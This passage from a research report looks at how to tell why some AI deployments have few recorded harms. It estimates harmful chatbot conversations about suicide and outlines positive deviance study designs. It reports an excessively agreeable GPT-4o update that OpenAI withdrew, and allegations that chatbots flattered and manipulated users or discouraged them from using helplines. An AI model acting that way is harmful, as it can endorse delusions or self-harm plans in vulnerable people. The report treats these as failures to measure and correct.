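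The model then estimated how many conversations each entry represented. Two of the group entries account for nearly all of the 2025 total, which ranges from 10,014 to 110,025. One was OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. The other was an assessment, across several platforms, of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote suicide and other harms. The range is wide because it is unclear how many harmful conversations these two represent. Without them, the total would probably be a few dozen at most.

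The jump from two in 2024 to more than 10,000 in 2025 therefore reflects a change in the kind of entry in the database, not a sudden rise in harm. The researchers also searched the OECD's monitor and found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and group accounts, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. OpenAI also added to its own record by publishing its statement.

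For a better estimate, the researchers combined figures from OpenAI with public data on chatbot use:

harmful conversations per week = weekly US users × 0.15% × share of undesired responses

According to OpenAI, 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations that include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Researchers used OpenAI's tests of successive models to estimate that 60% of responses in such conversations were undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

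In January 2024, about 34 million Americans used chatbots each week, which gives roughly 31,000 harmful conversations a week. By December 2025 there were about 243 million users, but a lower share of undesired responses brings the weekly number of harmful conversations to about 29,000. The yearly total of harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but all conversations of this kind rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from 60% to about a third.

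That is evidence that monitoring and correction help, at least within ChatGPT. The level is less certain than the direction, because OpenAI tested especially challenging conversations and ordinary ones may go better. The study also can't be used to compare products, since it assumes every chatbot responds as ChatGPT does. As of May 2026, Google had not published comparable figures for Gemini.

### Companions, age limits and long conversations

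The best evidence on design comes from *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The paper collects 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children and records the failure most directly involved in each. Misuse, weak governance and the setting in which a system was used appeared more often than defects in the model.

One of their examples is the death of a 14-year-old who had formed a relationship with a Character.AI chatbot over several months. They classified the main failure as a design that encourages people to depend on the chatbot or to treat it as human. They also noted that nothing in the app directed him to crisis help. Such a relationship can end in harm even if no single message is dangerous enough to trigger a filter, so a company that tests one answer at a time could miss the danger.

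The study describes which failures appear in reports but doesn't show that they caused the harm. The two people who classified each incident agreed only moderately on the type of failure, and the data don't include the number of children who used each product. Companionship can't explain the whole pattern, because OpenAI faces the most lawsuits and ChatGPT is a general assistant. The families' lawyers say OpenAI designed ChatGPT to build emotional intimacy too, and if so, the two products differ in degree.

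Age limits would address only some of the cases. Six of the seven people in the November 2025 suits against OpenAI were adults, and the man in the Connecticut case was 56. Knowing a user's age isn't enough either. The 13-year-old in North Carolina was using a school laptop, so Google had good reason to expect children to use the product there.

Conversation length is a more promising explanation. Mengesha and colleagues note that chatbots' responses tend to get worse as a conversation continues, though newer models have improved. By March 2026, the girl in the Gemini case was exchanging thousands of messages a month, according to her family's complaint. Memory could have a similar effect even when each conversation is short, because it lets a chatbot bring details from earlier chats into new ones.

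But people in distress may talk longer, so long conversations could be a sign of the problem as well as a cause. A company could test this by randomly giving some users shorter sessions or less memory and comparing how the chatbot responds when people in each group need help.

Any company can copy crisis referral (directing a user to a helpline or another person), but its timing and wording matter. One family suing OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT gave a 23-year-old in Texas a helpline number only after more than four hours of conversation about having a gun. Another alleges that it told a young woman that helplines "feel downright dangerous". If these accounts are accurate, ChatGPT would still have passed a checklist that covered only whether it offers crisis referral.

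### Withdrawing an update

The clearest correction on record involved GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model excessively agreeable, then withdrew the update within days, according to the Japanese tracking site 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう. An assistant that agrees with everything can endorse a delusion or a plan for self-harm. OpenAI could undo the change for all its users at once, much as Waymo can send new software to every car.

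OpenAI noticed the fault and withdrew the update within a few days, but that is a long time for a product of this size. ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users in January 2025. If 0.15% of them showed signs of suicidal planning in a given week, that would be 450,000 people. A staged release that started with 1% of users would expose 4,500 of them a week, which is still enough to reveal a common fault.

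Restoring the previous version also left any older faults in place. The plaintiffs in the November 2025 suits claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously flattering and manipulative. In Mengesha and colleagues' estimates, the large improvement in responses to suicidal users came with GPT-5 in August, more than three months after the withdrawal. But they use a single figure for the whole period up to July, so their estimates can't show whether the withdrawal helped.

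Testing before release could catch some of these faults. EdTech Law Center cites an evaluation by KORA, a non-profit research project, of the Gemini model that Google released in December 2025. The model failed dozens of measures of how it handled young people's mental health and passed only three. The center says this made it Google's most dangerous model yet, and alleges that executives knew of the danger. The evaluation can show that a model handles simulated conversations badly, but not how often real users come to harm.

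## How to tell the explanations apart

A clean record doesn't show which of the five explanations is right, but each predicts something different about what happens next. If testing made a system safe, for instance, it should be safe from its first day. If harm went unreported, it should surface once the law makes operators report it. A positive deviance study of AI could test these predictions. Hospitals that run AI tools are the most promising place for one, because many use similar tools and researchers can check what happened to the patients. Nobody appears to have done such a study yet.

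### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what to expect from a deployment with a clean record if a single explanation accounts for it.

| Explanation | Scope widens | Reporting becomes compulsory | Outsiders search for harm | Other operators copy the practice | Same deployment followed for longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Failures rise only where testing didn't cover the new tasks | Few new serious failures | Few unknown serious failures | Their failure rate is lower from the day of release | Rate is low from the start and stays low until the system or its use changes |
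| Narrow scope | Serious failures rise, even with the same model | Many small errors, few serious failures | Many small errors, few serious failures | Serious failures fall with no gain in accuracy | Rate stays low while the limits stay |
| Monitoring | Failures rise, then fall as the operator fixes new faults | Many near misses, few serious failures | Mostly faults the operator already knows about | Failures fall gradually | Rate falls after each fix, and old faults don't return |
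| Chance or survivorship | Failures rise roughly in line with use | Few new serious failures | Few unknown serious failures | No improvement | Rate moves towards the average |
| Unreported harm | The record may stay clean whatever happens | Recorded failures jump | Many failures missing from the record | Recorded failures may fall, but true harm doesn't | The record stays clean, or old cases surface late |

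Compulsory reporting and outside searches are the best tests for unreported harm, but they can't separate luck from skill, because a lucky operator really has had few failures. An investigator can separate the two by checking whether a practice also helps other operators who copy it, as it should if it works. To tell whether testing or monitoring reduced failures, the investigator needs to know when the failure rate fell.

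Real events are seldom this clear. When Waymo widened its scope to freeways, its cars began entering closed lanes. This fits the view that limits on where the cars drove had kept them safe, but also the view that Waymo hadn't tested closed lanes well enough. If monitoring worked, the problem should have appeared and then gone away, but Waymo still had no final fix in late November 2026.

Changes in the law can make the comparison fairer. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) suggests comparing places that start to require human control of AI at different times. The same method would work for reporting rules. Suppose recorded incidents rise from 4 to 20 per million uses in a state that makes reporting compulsory, and from 4 to 5 in a similar state that doesn't. The rule then accounts for about 15 of the 16 extra incidents per million uses in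 the first state. A reporting rule doesn't make a system more dangerous, so most of those 15 were probably already happening but weren't recorded.

Srivastava and Sah also propose using rules with a cut-off. If a bank must have a person review every payment above $10,000, researchers can compare payments just above that amount with payments just below it. The two groups should be alike in most ways except for the review.

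### Counting the faults that did no harm

Near misses can show which safeguard is working. Srivastava and Sah write the expected loss from one decision as a product:

expected loss = probability of a fault × probability that the fault causes harm × average severity of the harm

Testing mainly makes faults less likely. Monitoring makes a fault less likely to cause harm, and scope limits can do the same and also make any harm less severe.

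In their invented example, a lender's model handles 1,000 credit applications a month and gets 30 of them wrong. If 85% of those faults take effect before anyone stops them, the lender causes 25.5 incidents a month. If staff review lowers that share to 15%, the lender causes 4.5. The model is equally unreliable in both cases, but an outsider who saw only the incidents might think the lender had a better model in the second case. The outsider could correct that mistake by checking a log of the faults that staff caught.

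The three terms are not always independent. Srivastava and Sah assume that the level of automation doesn't affect how often faults occur, but they acknowledge that a company may test a highly automated system more carefully than others, or less carefully.

### Which fields suit the method

According to Bradley and colleagues, a positive deviance study needs a valid measure, real variation, openness, and enough organisations to test the ideas on. The four kinds of AI deployment meet these conditions to different degrees.

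| Field | Valid measure | Real variation | Openness | Enough organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical AI | Good for accuracy, poor for harm to patients | Yes: eight retinal systems caught between 84% and 99% of the cases needing referral | Mixed: companies publish trials, but 17 of the 25 invited to the London test stayed out | Yes, if researchers compare hospitals or clinics |
| Payment fraud | Good for missed fraud, poor for honest customers refused | Probably, but banks don't publish comparable figures | Poor: details could help criminals as well as competitors | Yes: many banks issue cards |
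| Driverless cars | Good: injury crashes per mile | Yes: Cruise crashed about four times as often per mile as Waymo | Mixed: crash reports are public, internal lists of near misses are not | No: only a few companies |
| Consumer assistants | Poor: companies don't publish comparable rates of harm | Probably | Poor: OpenAI has published some figures on conversations about suicide, but Google had not by May 2026 | Few developers, though many schools and employers provide assistants |

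Driverless cars have the best measure but too few operators for a statistical test. Overall, medical AI comes closest to a suitable test case, as long as the study compares hospitals rather than manufacturers. Hospitals that use the same tool face similar constraints, but they can differ in how they train staff, which patients they use it on and what they do when it makes a mistake. Because they all receive the same product, the study would show little about the manufacturer's own testing, but it would be a better test of scope limits and monitoring.

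The number of organisations a study needs depends on its question. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) simulates software teams that use AI. Under ideal conditions, about 50 teams were enough to detect a four-point effect on software stability, but it took several hundred to find out whether the effect depended on a team's capability. Hospitals are messier than simulated teams, so a real study would probably need more.

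Samples of that size are possible in health care. *Health service quality in 2929 facilities in six low-income and middle-income countries* used national surveys to look for what distinguishes the best primary care facilities from weaker ones.

### The heart attack studies

Bradley and colleagues' work on heart attack treatment is the best model for the whole process. The team chose hospitals that consistently met the 90-minute target, sent interviewers in pairs, recorded the conversations and looked for themes that recurred across hospitals. The interviews suggested both specific procedures and broader features, such as shared goals and doctors who led the effort.

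The survey of 365 hospitals tested the procedures. Besides the single call and the early alert from the ambulance, three practices were associated with faster treatment:

- letting emergency doctors summon the treatment team instead of waiting for a cardiologist (8 minutes faster)
- giving staff prompt feedback on their times (9 minutes)
- expecting the team to arrive within 20 to 30 minutes of the call, rather than later (16 minutes)

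The treatment times came from a separate national source, so hospitals couldn't improve their results by giving flattering answers. But usually a single employee, often the director of quality improvement, described the hospital's practices, and that person could be wrong about what happened on a night shift.

In the campaign that followed, 38 professional associations and agencies helped spread the practices through toolkits, online seminars and workshops. Hospitals that had been members for at least three months met the target more often than hospitals outside the campaign. This is weak evidence that the campaign worked, because hospitals that were more determined to improve may have been more likely to join.

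The team later used the same method to study deaths within 30 days of a heart attack, which is closer to the problem of serious AI failures. *The use of positive deviance approach to improve health service delivery* (Kassie, Eakin and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers chose hospitals that had ranked in the top or bottom 5% over two years. They conducted 158 interviews at 11 hospitals, then surveyed 533 hospitals.

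Several practices were associated with lower death rates. Hospitals where both doctors and nurses championed better care had a rate 0.88 percentage points lower than those where only nurses did. Monthly meetings with ambulance staff to review cases were associated with a rate 0.70 points lower, or 7 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

Kassie and colleagues also report a later attempt to change the culture of ten hospitals. The death rate fell by 1.07 points in the six hospitals where the culture changed substantially, compared with 0.23 in the other four. That is encouraging, but nobody assigned which hospitals would change, so the six may have been improving for other reasons.

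### Studies that stop halfway

Few teams go that far. Baxter, Taylor and colleagues (2015), in *What methods are used to apply positive deviance within healthcare organisations*, reviewed 37 articles from 22 projects. Most projects stopped after identifying top performers and suggesting reasons for their success. Six articles tested those ideas to some extent, but three of them did so only at the original site. Only the study of heart attack deaths properly tested its ideas in a larger, more representative sample.

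Baxter and colleagues count 12 projects that had a comparison group and seven that looked only at top performers, although they write in their summary that comparison groups were rare. The criteria for selecting top performers were also often loose. One study classed 40% of its sample as positive deviants, and another chose winners of an annual award.

The problems have persisted. Kassie and colleagues reviewed 125 articles and found 12 that chose top performers by recommendation and six with unclear selection criteria. They also warn that a hospital's rank may have changed by the time researchers visit. *Characteristics and Practices of High-Performing Centers in Organ Donor Identification and Referral*, a Canadian study, covers three top sites and leaves testing to a later national programme.

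A comparison group helps, but it can't replace the larger test. *Organizational factors associated with Health Care Provider (HCP) influenza campaigns* compares three US veterans' medical sites that had high staff vaccination rates for three years with three that had low rates. The researchers looked for practices present at every high-rate site and absent from every low-rate one.

Suppose half of all sites have some practice that makes no difference. The chance that all three high sites have it and all three low sites lack it is 1 in 64 (0.5⁶). If the interviews bring up 100 such practices, one or two will fit the pattern by luck.

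### Choosing the hospitals and the question

Suppose researchers want to know why some hospitals have so few serious failures with AI tools that flag bleeding on brain scans. They should first list every hospital that started using such a tool between two dates, using manufacturers' customer lists and hospitals' purchasing records. The list must include hospitals that have since stopped using the tool, to avoid survivorship bias. Researchers should publish the list before anyone looks at outcomes, so nobody can later drop an awkward case.

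The researchers also need to state exactly what they are counting. Mengesha and colleagues recommend a *monitoring question* with four parts: who is at risk, what exposes them, which countable harm they might suffer, and over what period. For the hospital study, the question could be, "Among emergency patients whose brain scans an AI tool checks, how many each calendar year have treatment delayed because the tool failed to flag a bleed?" This question excludes harm from false alarms, which would need a separate question.

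### Grading the evidence

Mengesha and colleagues sort evidence into four tiers and grade harm and exposure separately. The examples in the table are for the hospital study.

| Tier | Source of the estimate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement by an authoritative source | Complete logs of the scans the tool checked |
| 2 | Several partial sources combined | Delayed treatments estimated from a sample of scans and later hospital admissions |
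| 3 | Experts' judgement of a plausible range | Radiologists' estimate of how often staff catch bleeds the tool missed |
| 4 | No estimate | Experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100 |

The result is only as good as the weaker of the two grades, so a hospital with perfect usage logs but no information about harm has no usable failure rate.

Mengesha and colleagues use driverless cars as an example. US operators reported 537 crashes involving injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, which is tier 1 evidence. The researchers had to estimate the mileage from industry figures and Waymo's announcements, which are tier 2 evidence, and got 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The number of crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

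The 2025 mileage depends on Waymo's share of all driverless miles. The researchers averaged Waymo's 49% share of an earlier mileage estimate and its 68% share of crash reports. Using only one of these shares would put the 2025 rate at about 4.4 or 7.5 crashes per million miles, so the rate fell either way. But the drop doesn't show that any one company became safer, because safer companies may have driven a larger share of the miles.

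### Searching for harm independently

The hospitals' own incident records would not be enough, since the hospital with the fewest recorded incidents might just be the worst at noticing harm. Outside radiologists should reread a random sample of scans without seeing the AI's results, and researchers should follow those patients through later admissions. Missed bleeds are uncommon, so sampling more heavily from patients who returned to hospital within a few days would be efficient, as long as the analysis corrects for it.

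If the outsiders find 50 delayed treatments and the hospitals had recorded 20 of them, the detection share is 40%. The researchers need this figure for hospitals with good, average and poor records, because a difference in detection share between these groups could create a false pattern.

Data on near misses must come from a different source, because the staff who caught a mistake may be the only people who know about it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends making near misses easy to report and protecting people who raise concerns. All the hospitals would have to set this up before the study began, because better reporting can make a hospital look worse.

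### Comparing practices and testing them

The researchers can then rank the hospitals on the first part of their record and keep the later part for the split-period test. They should visit some of the best hospitals and some average and poor ones. To avoid hindsight bias, people who don't know a hospital's results should judge which practices it followed, using training materials, software settings and meeting minutes.

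At least two people should judge each hospital independently. A common measure of their agreement is *kappa*, which is 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Srivastava and Sah recommend a kappa above 0.75 for coding how automated a system is. That is demanding, since when Mengesha and colleagues had people judge whether database entries matched a monitoring question, the average kappa between pairs of people was 0.56 for driverless car injuries and 0.68 for chatbots.

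The practices that distinguish the best hospitals are only possible explanations for their low incident rates. The researchers should check them across the other hospitals on the list, then use new deployments to test the ones that hold up. Among hospitals about to install the tool, they could randomly choose half to adopt a practice at once and half to adopt it a year later. If the first group has fewer incidents during that year, the practice probably caused the difference, which a survey of any size couldn't show.

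The main obstacle is the small number of serious failures. To study whether more automation leads to more harm, Srivastava and Sah want more than 500 incidents, including at least 75 from systems with little automation, which would give a 90% chance of detecting a threefold difference. A hospital study would probably have to count near misses and minor incidents as well. That is reasonable only if these have the same causes as serious failures. In the brain scan example they often would, since a missed bleed can lead to a near miss, a minor incident or a serious failure.

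Updates to the tool are another difficulty. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* argues that each more capable generation of systems needs its own safety evidence, whatever the safety record of earlier ones. If the manufacturer replaces the model during the study, the researchers should analyse the two versions separately.

### Allowing for incidents that nobody reported

Suppose the study finds that hospitals without a weekly review of the tool's mistakes have 30 recorded incidents per million scans, while hospitals with one have 10. The risk ratio is 3. But each group may have incidents missing from its record, and the share could differ between them. If up to a fraction *u* of either group's incidents may be missing, the true ratio lies between two bounds:

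lowest ratio = recorded ratio × (1 − u)

highest ratio = recorded ratio / (1 − u)

The lower bound assumes that hospitals without a review recorded everything and those with one missed as much as possible. The upper bound assumes the opposite.

| Largest share of incidents that may be missing | Lowest true ratio | Highest true ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 20% | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 6.0 |
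| 67% | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 15.0 |

The weekly review still looks helpful if up to half the incidents could be missing. If as many as two thirds could be missing, the data are compatible with no benefit, and if even more could be missing, the review could be harmful. The independent search matters because it can reduce the uncertainty about missing incidents. If it finds that both groups record between 60% and 80% of their incidents, the true ratio must be between 2.25 and 4.

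### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Even with complete records, the weekly review might not be what made those hospitals safer. Hospitals that hold one may also have more staff. The *E-value* measures how strong a hidden cause such as understaffing would have to be to explain the whole association. Srivastava and Sah give the formula for a risk ratio RR:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

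For a risk ratio of 3, this is 3 + √6, or about 5.4. Understaffing could explain the result if it were 5.4 times as common in hospitals without a review and made incidents 5.4 times as likely. For example, every hospital without a review might be understaffed, compared with about 18% of those with one. If a well-staffed hospital has an incident rate of 1, the hospitals without a review would average 5.4 and the others about 1.8 (0.18 × 5.4 + 0.82 × 1), so the ratio would be 3 even if the review did nothing. If either factor were smaller than 5.4, the other would have to be larger.

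Smaller associations are easier to explain away. A risk ratio of 1.5 has an E-value of only 2.4.

For example, Lee and colleagues found that medical devices without clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Recalls are rare enough to treat this odds ratio as a risk ratio, so the E-value is about 5.0. The lower end of the confidence interval, 1.6, has an E-value of about 2.6.

One possible hidden cause is whether a device includes hardware, as about 26% of devices did in Ren and colleagues' analysis. Including hardware multiplied the recall rate by 4.45. If 41% of the devices with no reported study and 15% of the others included hardware, that difference alone would produce a ratio of about 1.6. To produce the full 2.8, the shares would have to be about 58% and 2%. Hardware could therefore explain a good part of the association but probably not all of it. Researchers with the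 device data could count the real shares, which would be more informative than an E-value.

An E-value also doesn't account for chance or missing reports, and several modest hidden causes can add up to a strong one. It is most useful for judging whether a specific rival explanation is strong enough to take seriously.

### What researchers have done so far

Searches of preprint archives, the medical library PubMed Central and the wider web found no study that applied positive deviance to AI deployments. Someone may have done one under another name, or a company may have done one without publishing it.

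The closest work addresses different questions. MIT Sloan (2026) describes a study of a healthcare organisation with 141 AI tools in use. Successful projects differed from failed ones in how well staff were supported to keep experimenting together, rather than in the technology. But the study counted a project as successful if the organisation adopted the tool widely, and a widely adopted tool can still be harmful. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) looks at how organisations and their incentives affect safety, but draws its lessons from past disasters.

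Srivastava and Sah describe the data needed to test their theory but leave the test to others. They think the most direct way to get the data is to work with the organisations that run the systems and use their private audit records.
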